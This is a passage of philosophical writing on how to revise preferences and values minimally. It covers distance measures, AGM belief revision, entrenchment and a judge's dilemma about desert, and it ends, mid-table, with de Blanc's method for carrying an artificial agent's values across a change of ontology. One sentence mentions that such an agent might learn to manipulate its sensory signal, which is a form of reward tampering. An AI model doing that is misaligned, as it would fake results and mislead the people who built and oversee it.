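Grüne-Yanoff connects each of his measures for values with a picture of what revision involves. If the diner's mind contains something like a numbered label for each restaurant, changing her preferences means finding a label, erasing the number and writing another. It doesn't matter how different the new number is, so she should count the labels she rewrites. If the degrees of liking are basic, the effort is in moving away from an old degree, so she should add up the distances.

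He prefers to count pairs. He thinks this is the most natural way to compare two rankings and that the number of changed comparisons is what matters in judging how large a revision is. He also notes that it sorts the twelve rankings into five levels of distance, while his other two measures sort them into only three. Where those two measures give the same closest or most distant rankings, counting pairs gives them too.

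That last point is weak evidence, because the closest rankings they agree on are so close to the old one that almost any sensible measure would pick them. A plain count of pairs is also a doubtful measure of how hard a revision is, because some preferences are much harder to change than others. The count ignores this, as does a count of values.

A larger example makes it harder to choose between counting pairs and counting values. Suppose a woman ranks ten restaurants and then gets food poisoning at her favourite, which drops to last place. She has reversed nine pairs but changed only one value. A man with the same ranking swaps his first restaurant with his second, his third with his fourth, and so on down the list, which reverses five pairs and changes five values. Her preferences have changed nearly twice as much as his if we count pairs, but only a fifth as much if we count values.

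In her case, counting values seems better, because she had one bad evening and has one thing to remember. But if she had published a guide comparing each restaurant with every other, she would have to correct nine of its 45 entries. People's moral values can also change in either way. A teacher who loses her faith in obedience may demote it below everything else she cares about, as in the food poisoning case. A judge who decides that mercy should outweigh consistency, but leaves both where they were relative to everything else, has changed a single comparison.

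The right measure depends on why the person wants a small change. If she wants to protect her plans, for instance, she can use Hansson's rule and give most weight to the comparisons her plans rely on.

### Preferences that nobody has formed

Anyone who counts pairs also has to decide which pairwise preferences exist. Grüne-Yanoff mentions that the menu at his favourite lunch spot has 23 items. A complete ranking of them contains 253 comparisons, and hardly anyone has made them all. Most would follow from the others by transitivity.

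He gives a case in which this matters. Nina and Paul (the names are invented) both prefer A to B and B to C. Paul also prefers A to C, but Nina has never compared the two. Both then come to prefer C to B, which doesn't force either of them to change any other preference. Paul's ranking is now A-C-B.

Next, both come to prefer B to A. Paul can't add this to his preferences for A over C and C over B without creating a cycle. He has to choose between the rankings B-A-C and C-B-A, each of which reverses two pairs. Nina can keep C over B, because she would only give it up to protect a preference for A over C, which she doesn't have.

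Grüne-Yanoff thinks this is the right answer for Nina, but to get it he has to require only that her preferences don't form a circle, because they don't cover every pair and so can't be a preference ordering. Bradley's numbers can't represent her preferences, because any values for A, B and C determine which of A and C she prefers.

His answer seems right, but it has the odd consequence that which revision is smallest can depend on a casual question. If a waiter had once asked Nina whether she liked A or C better, and she had said A, she would have been in Paul's position.

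None of these measures applies when the list of options changes. Cadilhac and colleagues describe a woman who prefers fish to soup until she tastes a soup with turmeric, a spice she had never heard of, and now prefers that soup to fish. To count reversals, we first have to decide whether her old option "soup" is the same as the new one, and measuring the distance between two different lists is a separate problem.

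### Postulates for revising preferences

Instead of beginning with a measure, one can begin by listing conditions that any good revision should satisfy. Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, do this by adapting the postulates of AGM theory. They first allow the result of a revision to be a set of rankings, such as the two tied for the diner. Their postulates are, in words:

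1. Every ranking in the result agrees with the new information.
2. If the new information is consistent with the old preferences, the person just adds it.
3. If the new information is consistent, so is the result.
4. It makes no difference how anyone words the old preferences or the new information.
5. Suppose some of the rankings left after a first piece of information also agree with a second piece. Then revising by both pieces at once gives exactly those rankings. (This combines their last two postulates.)

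Someone satisfies all of these if she orders every possible ranking by its closeness to her old one, with the old one closest, and then picks the closest rankings that agree with the new information. The pairwise distance gives one such order, and under it the diner ends up with B-C-A and C-A-B.

But the postulates also allow a much cruder measure. Haret and Wallner define a "drastic" distance, which is zero between a ranking and itself and some fixed positive number between any two different rankings. Someone who uses it adds new information to her old preferences when the two are consistent, and otherwise keeps only the new information. The diner would forget everything except C over A, and C-B-A would be as acceptable as the other two. Since this also satisfies every postulate, the postulates don't ensure that a change is small in any ordinary sense, which depends on the measure a person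 uses.

Haret and Wallner then ask whether a person can always state the result as a single list of preferences, such as "C over A, and A over B". They prove that she can't if she uses the pairwise distance, or any other measure that meets these conditions:

- The distance is the same in both directions.
- It doesn't depend on the names of the options.
- It ignores the parts where two rankings match.
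- It agrees with the pairwise distance whenever that makes one ranking closer than another.

For example, the diner's rankings C-A-B and B-C-A share only one preference, C over A. If she writes down only that preference, her list also fits C-B-A, the ranking that the measure excluded.

If the diner deals with the tie by keeping only what the tied answers share, she loses both A over B and B over C, just as if she had used the drastic distance. Yet she knows that at least one of the two preferences survives. Hansson can express this because he allows several rankings to describe a person at once, and allows her to hold "one or the other" without holding either.

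Sometimes a person needs one answer. Haret and Wallner's example is a streaming service that has to display an arthouse film, a biopic and a comedy in some order. For such cases they propose a procedure based on neighbours in the old ranking, such as A over B and B over C. They reason that nobody could have inferred these from other preferences, so the person probably formed them directly. She ranks these neighbouring comparisons by how strongly she holds them, and then builds the new ranking as follows:

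- She begins with the new information and every old preference that isn't part of a circle with it.
- She adds the neighbouring comparisons one at a time, strongest first.
- She skips any that would create a circle.

In the earlier example, she ranks A-B-C-D and then comes to prefer C over A. Her preferences for A, B and C over D are not part of any circle, so she keeps them. If A over B is the strongest of her neighbouring comparisons, she adds it next. B over C would then complete a circle, so she leaves it out and arrives at C-A-B-D. If B over C is the strongest instead, she arrives at B-C-A-D. Either way, she breaks the circle by dropping the weaker of the two old preferences in it. The student with circular career preferences could choose between her three tied rankings in the same way.

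Haret and Wallner support the procedure with further postulates. The most important is that, when the new information is consistent, the new ranking must come entirely from that information, the old preferences, and whatever follows from them. This postulate excludes C-B-A-D, the answer that squared shifts gave, because neither the diner's old ranking nor her new preference supports C over B or B over A. It also excludes B-C-D-A, because nothing supports D over A.

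According to their main theorem, a method that always gives one ranking satisfies these postulates exactly when it works from a strict ranking of neighbouring comparisons. The theorem needs some restriction, because their procedure can fail to produce a complete ranking when the new information contains two preferences. Suppose someone ranks A-B-C-D, with B over C as her weakest comparison, and then comes to prefer C to A and D to B. The procedure puts C first and B last but leaves the order of A and D undecided. This doesn't happen with a single new preference.

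Even then, giving up the weakest comparison can reverse more pairs than necessary. Suppose she ranks A-B-C-D and comes to prefer D to A. If B over C is her weakest comparison, she ends up with C-D-A-B, which reverses four pairs, although D-A-B-C would have reversed only three. She has kept the comparisons she cares about most but reversed more pairs overall. If she holds B over C only weakly, this seems the better choice, but she can no longer defend it as the ranking with the smallest pairwise distance from her old one.

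### How hard it is to find the smallest change

A measure of change is useful only if a person can use it to find the smallest revision. In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan study how much work this takes. They count changed pairs, as Hansson's model can, but leave out complicated statements such as "one or the other" and allow people to have no preference between some options.

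They focus on removing a preference, which someone has to do before she can add its opposite. Their example is Alice, who ranks apples, pears, oranges and bananas in that order. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer them. She first has to give up her preference for apples over bananas. But she still prefers apples to pears and pears to bananas, so she could infer the old preference again. She could also infer it from her preferences for apples over oranges and oranges over bananas. To break both chains, she has to give up at least three preferences in all.

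In general, to remove X over Y, a person has to give up

(number of options between X and Y) + 1

preferences, and Alechina and colleagues prove that she never needs to give up more. For the diner, there is one restaurant between A and C, so the answer is two, which is also the number of pairs that B-C-A and C-A-B reverse.

Removing a tie can require more changes. If Alice thinks five wines are equally good and then decides that two are not equal, she has to separate one of the two from all four of the others.

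Alechina and colleagues also give a method for finding a smallest removal. Alice lists the fruits between apples and bananas and gives up her preference for each of them over bananas. Then she gives up her preference for apples over bananas. When she adds her new preference, bananas move to the top. Giving up apples over pears and apples over oranges instead would have been an equally small change, but it would have sent apples to the bottom.

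The time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of options. Someone ranking ten careers doesn't need to search through all the possible rankings, as long as her old ranking was consistent and she has to give up only one preference.

Removing several preferences at once is much harder. Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the smallest removal is then NP-hard, which means that unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, no method can solve every case in a time that stays manageable as the cases get larger. Their proof compares the task with a known hard problem. Suppose every town in a country has a road to every other, and the government wants to cut off certain pairs of towns from each other by closing as few roads as possible. Each town represents an option and each road a judgement that two options are equally good, so closing a road represents giving up a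 judgement.

Removing the preferences one by one doesn't avoid the difficulty, even if each step is as small as possible. Suppose a commuter prefers cycling to the bus and the bus to driving, and so also prefers cycling to driving. After a knee injury, she wants to withdraw both of her preferences for cycling. She starts with her preference for cycling over driving. Because it follows from the other two, she must also give up one of them, and she happens to give up her preference for the bus over driving. She then gives up her preference for cycling over the bus and has none left. If she had considered both removals together, she could have kept her preference for the bus over driving.

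With three ways of getting to work, she could notice this herself, and a computer could check every combination for a few dozen preferences at most. Someone revising a whole outlook can't count on either. She may be able to show that her revision is small, or that every part of it was needed given the rest, without ever knowing whether a smaller one would have worked.

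## Choosing which value gives way

A person with a complete list of repairs still has to choose one. Ruth, the magistrate with conflicting views about what people deserve, has nine options, since she can drop any of her four statements or reword one of them in five ways. Logicians who study belief change standardly advise giving up whatever is least entrenched, meaning whatever she protects least strongly when she has to give something up.

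### AGM theory

The advice comes from AGM theory, which grew partly out of the study of law. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had worked together on changes in legal codes, and Peter Gärdenfors had worked on the link between belief change and "if" sentences, before the three published the theory in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the theory represents a person's beliefs as a *logically closed* set of sentences, meaning that the set contains everything that follows from it. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading the set as what the person is committed to believing.

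The theory starts with a consistent set and a new sentence, so to apply it to Ruth we start before she read about the causes of crime. At that point she held that wrongdoers deserve to suffer (1), that nobody deserves to suffer for an act unless they were its ultimate source (2), and that there are wrongdoers (4). Together these imply that some people are the ultimate source of what they do, so she was committed to that too, whether or not she had ever thought about it. Her reading then convinced her that nobody is the ultimate source of what they do (3).

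The theory describes three operations on a set of beliefs K:

- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and whatever follows, and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p and enough else that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it.
- *Revision*, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

An equation named after Levi reduces revision to the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To accept (3), Ruth first stops believing its opposite, which means giving up at least one of (1), (2) and (4). This step, the contraction, involves all the difficult choices. She then adds (3).

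One AGM condition, called recovery, is meant to keep contractions small. If a person removes p from her beliefs and then adds it back, she should regain everything she lost. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, he learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery would require him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although he has no reason to believe either claim.

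Gärdenfors proposed that an order of entrenchment should guide contraction. Write p ≤ q for "q is at least as entrenched as p". His conditions are:

- If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- If p implies q, then p ≤ q.
- Either p ≤ (p and q) or q ≤ (p and q).
- If her beliefs are consistent, the sentences she doesn't believe, and only those, come at the bottom.
- Only logical truths come at the top.

The condition about implication makes a consequence at least as secure as the principle behind it, which may look backwards. But a person who rejects the consequence has to reject the principle too, while she can often give up the principle and still accept the consequence. Ruth could stop believing that all promises are binding and still think that she should keep her promise to her sister.

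Someone who removes p then keeps another belief q exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. (If p is a logical truth, she can't remove it and nothing changes.)

### Why no revision is the smallest

In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* (2000), Rott argues that AGM theory is not a formal version of minimal mutilation, though logicians often present it as one. He quotes leading contributors, himself included, in support of two slogans: change as little as possible, and when there is a choice, give up the least entrenched beliefs. He thinks the theories follow neither slogan.

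His argument against "change as little as possible" is a short proof. Suppose K is consistent and logically closed, and contains ¬p. Let K′ and K″ be two different consistent and logically closed revisions of K that accept p. Since they differ, one contains a sentence that the other lacks. Say s is in K″ but not in K′.

- "Not p, or s" is in K, because K contains ¬p. It is also in K″, because K″ contains s. It can't be in K′, because K′ contains p, and s would then follow. So K′ gives up a belief that K″ keeps.
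- "p and s" is in K″. It is not in K, which contains ¬p, or in K′, which lacks s. So K″ adds a belief that K′ doesn't.

Each revision therefore changes something that the other leaves alone, so we can't call either one smaller by showing that it makes only some of the other's changes. This holds for any two revisions that accept an unwelcome sentence. If we conclude that all of them are minimal, the slogan permits every one. If we instead tell the person to keep only what all the revisions have in common, she keeps the new sentence and its consequences but forgets everything else she believed, which Rott calls an amnesic revision.

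This seems to contradict the finding that some changes to a ranking are smaller than others. Martin, a colleague of Ruth's, ranks the aims of sentencing, from most to least important, as desert, protection, reform. He then comes to think that reform matters more than desert. His case has the same form as the diner's, so counting reversed pairs rules out reform-protection-desert, which reverses all three of his preferences. It leaves protection-reform-desert and reform-desert-protection.

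But the ranking we ruled out does better on the statement "If reform matters more than desert, it also matters more than protection." Martin's old ranking implied this statement, because logicians count an "if" statement of this kind as true whenever its first half is false. He would keep it by moving to reform-protection-desert and give it up by moving to protection-reform-desert.

We can also count all such statements. Any statement about the order of the three aims, however complicated, is true of some of the six possible rankings and false of the others. If we count statements that are true of the same rankings as one, there are 2⁶ = 64. Martin's old ranking makes 32 of them true. Whichever other ranking he moves to, he gives up 16 of these and accepts 16 new ones. All five alternatives, including a complete reversal, are therefore equally far from the old ranking. This is again the "drastic"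 distance that Haret and Wallner found their postulates allowed.

Counting pairs avoids this result only because it counts simple comparisons like "desert over protection" and ignores their logical combinations. That is sensible, since Martin has never thought about most of the combinations. But then we can't say how large a change is until we decide which items are basic.

### Choosing the basic items

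Counting only the beliefs a person gives up, not those she adds, doesn't solve the problem, because it has an absurd consequence that Alchourrón and Makinson discovered in 1982. Because Martin used to rank desert above reform, he was committed to both "If reform matters more than desert, there is life on Mars" and "If reform matters more than desert, there is no life on Mars". Once he accepts that reform matters more, he can't keep both. If he gives up as little as possible, he has to keep one of them, and so he acquires an opinion about life on Mars. He acquires an opinion on every other question in the same way.

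*Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle* (Schulte, 2001) traces the problem to logically closed sets, where a person can often lose fewer beliefs only by adding more. The conflict disappears if we list her basic beliefs and ignore changes in what merely follows from them. The smallest revision then adds only the new belief and removes just enough basic beliefs to keep the rest consistent with it. Martin's two statements about Mars were never basic, so losing both does not make the revision larger.

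But different lists can have the same consequences and still require different revisions. Suppose Martin worked out separately that desert matters more than protection and that protection matters more than reform. He has two basic items and must give up only one, which leaves him with reform-desert-protection or protection-reform-desert. Suppose instead that he copied the whole ranking from a training manual and has never compared any two of the aims. His only basic item is "The manual's ranking is right". Giving that up leaves only his new preference for reform over desert, so he may put protection anywhere.

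This seems the right result in both cases, because in the second he has no separate reason for the rest of the ranking once he thinks the manual is wrong. The list should therefore reflect what supports what, so a person can't write it just by looking at her ranking. Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, treat the comparisons between neighbouring items as basic. That is a good guess for someone who built her ranking one step at a time, but not for someone who copied it.

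### Keeping the less entrenched belief

Rott's other target is the advice to give up whatever is least entrenched. His example uses two unrelated sentences, and we can give them a meaning. Dora believes that eating meat is not wrong. She also believes, a little less firmly, that her brother is honest. Logic then commits her to "If my brother is honest, eating meat is not wrong". Her beliefs are in this order, from least to most entrenched:

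1. My brother is honest.
2. Eating meat is not wrong. (Equally entrenched: If my brother is honest, eating meat is not wrong.)
3. If eating meat is wrong, my brother is honest.

Dora then becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong. Her belief in her brother's honesty and the "if" statement on the second line together imply the opposite, so she can't keep both. According to the slogan, she should give up the less entrenched of the two and conclude that her brother is dishonest.

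AGM theory doesn't make this mistake. When Dora removes "Eating meat is not wrong", she keeps another belief only if the statement "Eating meat is not wrong, or" followed by that belief is more entrenched than what she is removing. For her belief in her brother's honesty, this "or" statement is equivalent to the third line, which is more entrenched, so she keeps that belief. For the "if" statement on the second line, the "or" statement is equivalent to the "if" statement itself, which is no more entrenched than what she is removing. She therefore gives up the "if" statement, even though it is more entrenched than her belief in her brother's honesty.

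Rott proves that such pairs exist whenever the new sentence is consistent, its denial is not among the person's least entrenched beliefs, and she doesn't forget everything else. The slogan does hold for two beliefs that together are equivalent to the denial of the new sentence. Ruth's statements (1), (2) and (4) together imply much more than that some people are ultimate sources, so the theory doesn't guarantee that she will drop the least entrenched of the three.

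Listing basic items also helps here. Dora believed the "if" statement only because she thought that eating meat was acceptable, so it doesn't belong on the list, and without it her brother's honesty never comes into question. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, reports a more general result by Bernhard Nebel. If a person has a finite list of basic beliefs and ranks them without ties, she can drop the lowest-ranked belief in each conflicting group and still satisfy all the AGM postulates for contraction. So Ruth can follow the slogan after all, as long as she applies it to the views she holds on their own account.

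Rott says that he takes no side on whether people should be less conservative, and that he is only denying that AGM theory rests on minimal change.

### When there is no smallest change

Ruth has nine repairs to choose from and Martin has three. If we can measure the size of each repair with a number, any finite list of repairs has a smallest one, but an infinite list may not.

Ozaki and Ribeiro (2026), in *Model Change for Description Logic Concepts*, study how to change a definition so that it covers a new case and as few others as possible. In one example, a definition that covers nothing must be widened to cover an endless chain. The language can express "a chain of at least ten links", or any other number, but not "an endless chain". "At least ten links" covers the endless chain but also many finite ones. "At least eleven" covers fewer unwanted cases, and each higher number covers fewer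 still, so no definition covers the fewest. Someone who wanted to give the smallest possible amount above a tenth of her income would have the same problem if she could divide money without limit.

Even where suitable operations exist, they may be impossible to compute. *Linear temporal logic* deals with statements about what will always or eventually happen. *Constructive Preference Relations* (2026) cites a proof by Klumpp and Ribeiro that this logic has uncountably many contraction operations that no computer program could perform. *An Abstract Worlds Semantic Framework for Belief Change Operators* (2026) offers weaker operations for logics that don't fit the AGM postulates, though some of these may be trivial. These results count against assuming that a smallest revision must exist for someone whose values concern an unlimited future, such as someone who has vowed never to do something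 again, but they don't affect rankings of a few options.

### Where entrenchment comes from

In *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that AGM theory needs an order of entrenchment but gives little guidance on how to obtain one. Rott describes entrenchment as how readily someone would give a belief up. One belief is more entrenched than another if she would keep the first and drop the second on learning that they are not both true. Ruth can usefully ask herself which of (1) and (2) she would keep, but her answer won't settle which one she *should* keep, which is what she wants to know.

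Entrenchment can't be the same thing as confidence, though confidence is the obvious place to look for a reason to give up one value rather than another. If Ruth is 90 per cent sure of each of two unrelated claims, she should be only 81 per cent sure that both are true. But Gärdenfors's conditions make "p and q" exactly as entrenched as the less entrenched of p and q. Confidence in a value may also come only from upbringing.

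Another possibility is to protect the view that the most other views depend on, which is why Quine protected logic. This leaves less to revise, and it gives Ruth a reason to keep (4), since she would have little use for apology or forgiveness if there were no wrongdoers. But a value can be wrong even if many others depend on it. A gangster's loyalty, for example, may support nearly everything else he cares about, which makes it more harmful.

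A simple ranking also can't account for how many beliefs each option gives up. Doyle imagines a person who has to give up either a thousand beliefs or one that ranks just above all of them. If she compares only the best belief that each option would keep, she gives up the thousand, even though each is nearly as valuable as the one she keeps. She would do better to add up the beliefs' values or count each belief as a vote.

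Gärdenfors appealed to explanatory power. A scientist should usually give up a report of a single fact before a law of nature, because the law explains more. A moral principle, too, might deserve protection because it explains someone's judgements about many different cases. Explanatory power is a better criterion than counting what depends on the principle, because it measures how well the principle supports the judgements. However, it is no reason to protect the principle if a rival explains the judgements equally well, or if the judgements are prejudices.

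Someone can also ask which values she would prefer to have. Haret and Wallner credit the economist Amartya Sen with the idea of using preferences about preferences to settle conflicts among them, and they connect it with the work of Richard Jeffrey, Harry Frankfurt and Robert Nozick. A man who enjoys gossip may wish that he didn't, which gives him a reason to give up that enjoyment when it conflicts with a friendship. But it isn't obvious that a preference deserves more authority because it is about another preference. A soldier who pities his prisoners may wish that he could stop, because he has learned to think of pity as weakness, but his pity is better than his wish to be rid of it.

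### Choosing revisions by preference

Doyle, a computer scientist, thinks a person should weigh all such considerations together. He argues that the reason for conserving beliefs is economic, since beliefs are useful and take effort to acquire. Logic, in his view, gives no reason to conserve them, because it is concerned with whether beliefs are consistent and inferences sound. He proposes that a person rank the belief systems she could move to, taking into account everything that matters to her, and choose one that no other outranks.

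Someone who follows Doyle's proposal will satisfy the AGM postulates for contraction if she never prefers believing less to believing more. Otherwise, she may violate several of them. Doyle thinks believing less is sometimes better. Winston Smith, in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be safer if he didn't know certain facts about his world. It is even easier to find values that someone would be better off without, such as a sense of honour that obliges him to avenge every insult.

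If two beliefs conflict and are equally entrenched, AGM theory has a person give up both. Doyle points out that this can leave her worse off than giving up either one alone, and he would let her choose which to keep, as Neurath would have.

The hard part is combining considerations that disagree. Doyle's examples include how specific a belief is, how recently the person adopted it, how probable it is and how authoritative its source was. He and Michael Wellman adapted a famous theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. They proved that with more than two options, no method of combining criteria meets all of these conditions:

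- It turns any set of criteria, including incomplete ones, into a single consistent ordering.
- If some criterion favours X over Y and none favours Y over X, the overall ordering favours X.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No criterion always gets its way regardless of the others.
- If any criterion compares X with Y, so does the overall ordering.

Majority voting can leave Ruth with the same kind of circle as the student choosing a career. If she ranks three repairs as X-Y-Z on one criterion, Y-Z-X on another and Z-X-Y on a third, then X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. She can avoid the circle by ranking her criteria by importance and using each one only to break ties left by those above it, but then the lower criteria can never outweigh the top one. Doyle thinks such fixed orders are inflexible and will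 need constant correction by hand.

Ruth faces a further difficulty when she applies the proposal to values. Doyle uses preferences to choose between beliefs. He notes that these preferences may change, but he considers them only as they are at one moment. But Ruth's preferences are part of what she is revising. If she rejects a repair because burglars would get off too lightly, she is relying on (1), which is one of the statements in dispute.

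She can partly avoid this circle by judging the repairs only by values that all of them would leave in place. If the nine repairs would leave her with the value systems V₁, V₂, …, V₉, she uses what is common to them all:

V₁ ∩ V₂ ∩ … ∩ V₉.

In the same way, Neurath's sailors stand on planks they are not about to replace. Ruth's common values include honesty, concern for victims and a wish not to cause needless suffering. These may not be enough to settle the matter, and they may be less independent of her belief in desert than they look. Her concern for victims, for instance, might partly be a wish to see them avenged. But at least she won't be using her belief in desert to justify keeping that same belief.

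### Three positions on desert

Philosophers who write about free will have defended several of Ruth's options. Derk Pereboom would have her give up (1). As the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains, he holds that our actions ultimately result from factors beyond our control, so we are never responsible in the sense of *basic desert*. To be responsible in this sense is to deserve praise or blame regardless of any good it would do. He therefore also rejects (1a), that wrongdoers deserve blame. He replaces basic desert with a forward-looking kind of responsibility.

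Manuel Vargas would rather revise the concept. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he accepts that ordinary thinking about responsibility partly conflicts with determinism, and he argues that the kind of free will this part requires is implausible. But many concepts have survived the discovery that people were wrong about their subject. When people learned that water was very different from what they had believed, they didn't conclude that there was no water. For Ruth, the nearest repair is (2a), under which nobody deserves to suffer for an act they did not choose. Vargas would then justify praise and blame by what they achieve.

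Vargas argues, in part, that revising the concept of moral responsibility departs less from ordinary thinking than abandoning it does, which is minimal mutilation applied to a concept. Critics reply that basic desert is central to the ordinary concept, so a version without it departs much further than he admits. In *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility*, McCormick thinks revisionists can answer the charge that they have changed the subject. She is more worried about whether the revised concept keeps its moral authority.

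Shaun Nichols thinks that "Free will does not exist" and "Free will isn't what we thought" can both be correct in suitable contexts. *Free Will Eliminativism* (Caruso 2015) sets out Nichols's argument before criticising it. He holds that speakers use two conventions for what a word refers to, sometimes for the same word. On a strict convention, a word refers to something only if enough of the associated theory is true. When people found out that nobody had magical powers, for example, they concluded that there were no witches. On a liberal convention, a word refers to whatever people originally applied it to, however wrong they were about it. People used to think that whales were fish, and when they found out otherwise they kept the word and corrected the theory.

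Caruso replies that even the liberal convention leads to elimination. He thinks people probably introduced the term "free will" to name something in their experience of acting freely, and that this experience is mistaken. This is too quick, because people also named the sunrise after a mistaken experience, that of the sun moving upwards, and sunrises still exist. Caruso would need to show that "free will" names the experience itself, or something that could exist only if it were just as people experience it.

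If Nichols is right, Ruth can't settle the case by appealing to the meaning of "deserve", so she has to look at what she would give up with each repair.

### Ruth's decision

None of the sources of entrenchment gives Ruth a good reason to drop (4). If she goes by confidence, she might drop (3), which is new to her and goes well beyond her evidence. Studies of genes and upbringing can show what makes crime more likely, but they hardly prove that nobody is the ultimate source of any act. AGM theory assumes that she accepts the new sentence, but she could reconsider it.

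If Ruth gave up (3), she would have to believe that every wrongdoer is the ultimate source of the wrong they did. Vargas (2009), in *Revisionism about Free Will*, objects to libertarianism, the view that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism, partly because of the moral harm of relying on it given the current evidence. The objection would apply to Ruth, because she would be making people suffer based on a claim she can't support. She can take it seriously without believing in desert, since it requires only her wish not to cause needless suffering.

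If Ruth keeps (3), her confidence in two judgements is a reason to adopt (2a). She is certain that a sleepwalker who breaks a window doesn't deserve to suffer, and almost as certain that a torturer does, and (2a) lets her keep both judgements. If nobody can be the ultimate source of an act they didn't choose, (2a) also follows from (2), so it is at least as entrenched as (2) by Gärdenfors's conditions.

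Counting dependents gives the same answer. Nearly all the excuses that Ruth accepts in court involve someone who didn't choose what happened, and she would keep those. She would lose only the more general excuse for people who did choose, but whose history made them the sort of person who would make that choice. Dropping (1) would force more changes, because she would need a new justification for every sentence she has passed, although she could justify many of them as protecting the public.

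Explanatory power could favour either side. In one hypothetical case, a scientist secretly controls a man's genes and upbringing from birth so that he will become a burglar. The man chooses his burglaries as deliberately as any other burglar does. If Ruth thinks that he doesn't deserve to suffer, (2) explains why and (2a) doesn't, which supports Pereboom. But she also thinks that a burglar whose parents beat him deserves *less* punishment than one who had every advantage. Together, (2) and (3) imply that both deserve none at all, so they can't explain the difference. A version of (2a) that took account of how hard it was to choose otherwise could explain it.

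Her preferences about her preferences favor Pereboom's view if she dislikes the part of herself that wants burglars to suffer. They might instead favor Vargas's view if she thinks regarding people as deserving is a way of respecting them. She should distrust that thought if it is her old belief in desert restated in politer terms.

The most conservative criteria favour (2a), while the other two depend on judgements Ruth has yet to make. The common values help most with the decision. If she keeps desert and is wrong, people will suffer for a reason that doesn't exist. Wrongly giving it up would mean that some people suffer less than they deserve, but only someone who already believes in desert would count that as a loss in itself. This difference favours dropping (1), at least while she is on the bench, even though it is the larger change.

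In court, the choice between Pereboom and Vargas may matter less than it seems. Both would have her justify a prison sentence by what it achieves, so she might well give the burglar the same eighteen months on either view. The two views would differ on whether she could honestly tell him that he deserved them.

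## Carrying values into a new picture of the world

Ruth's reading changed what she believed about burglars, but her picture of the world still contained burglars, choices and prison sentences. Some discoveries remove the thing that someone valued. Suppose Anna grew up believing that the dead watch the living. Every Sunday she tidies her mother's grave because she believes her mother sees it and is pleased. In middle age she stops believing that the dead see anything. Her mother being pleased was one of the states of affairs she cared about most, and her new ontology doesn't contain it.

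Counting reversed pairs can't help her, because that method compares two rankings of the same options. She has to decide which of the things she now believes in, if any, should take on the value of the things she no longer believes in.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the same difficulty for machines. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. If a quantum ontology replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer basic or even clearly defined, and the goal no longer determines how good a state is. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

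An agent could avoid such crises by caring only about what it senses, because its possible sensations stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change things in the world. A signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent might learn to manipulate it. Anna could object on similar grounds. She wanted her mother to be pleased, and a convincing dream of her mother thanking her would not have been as good.

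### De Blanc's method

De Blanc translates each state of the new ontology into the old one and looks up what the agent used to think of it. The hard part is choosing the translation. His procedure has four steps:

1. Describe both ontologies in the same form. Each has a finite number of states. For every action, a table gives the probabilities of the next state, and another table gives the probabilities of what the agent will sense in each state. The possible actions and sensations are the same in both ontologies.
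2. Consider pairs of maps, with φ going from new states to old ones and ψ from old to new. A map can spread one state over several others by giving each a probability.
3. Choose the pair that lets each ontology predict the other as well as possible.
4. Give each new state the average value of the old states that φ maps it to, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc writes φ⁻¹ for ψ, though neither map has to undo the other exactly.

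To use the old ontology to predict what an action x will do in the new one, the agent translates its present state with φ, looks up the result of x in the old ontology, and translates that back with ψ. Write T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ for the old and new tables for action x. The combined prediction is ψT₀ˣφ, read from right to left, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. Sensations don't need translating back. If A₀ and A₁ are the old and new tables of sensations, A₀φ should be close to A₁. The new ontology should predict the old one in the same way, so de Blanc minimises

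Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If the correct probabilities are pᵢ and the approximate ones are qᵢ, then

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

This is zero when the two agree, and it becomes large when q gives little probability to something that p makes likely. For a whole table, de Blanc adds up the divergences for every starting state. (His printed formula also translates the sensations back, which the sizes of the tables don't allow. His text describes the version given here.)

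The total is zero if the ontologies differ only in how they label their states. De Blanc expects an old and a new ontology to be similar, because both are models of the same reality. His method resembles minimal mutilation in that it looks for the translation that preserves as much of the old structure as possible. But the formula doesn't include the agent's values, so two agents with the same pair of ontologies and opposite goals will get the same translation. This prevents an agent from bending the translation towards a convenient answer, but also from taking more care over the distinctions that matter most to it.

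### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end, which has a value of 1, while the other places have a value of 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

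De Blanc's program started with random maps and made small changes that reduced the total until no small change reduced it further. The result depended on the starting point, so he ran the program ten times and kept the best result. The table shows the map φ from that run and the values that follow from it. The last column is for a goal he did not consider.

| New place, from the left | Old place it maps to | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is the second place |
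|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
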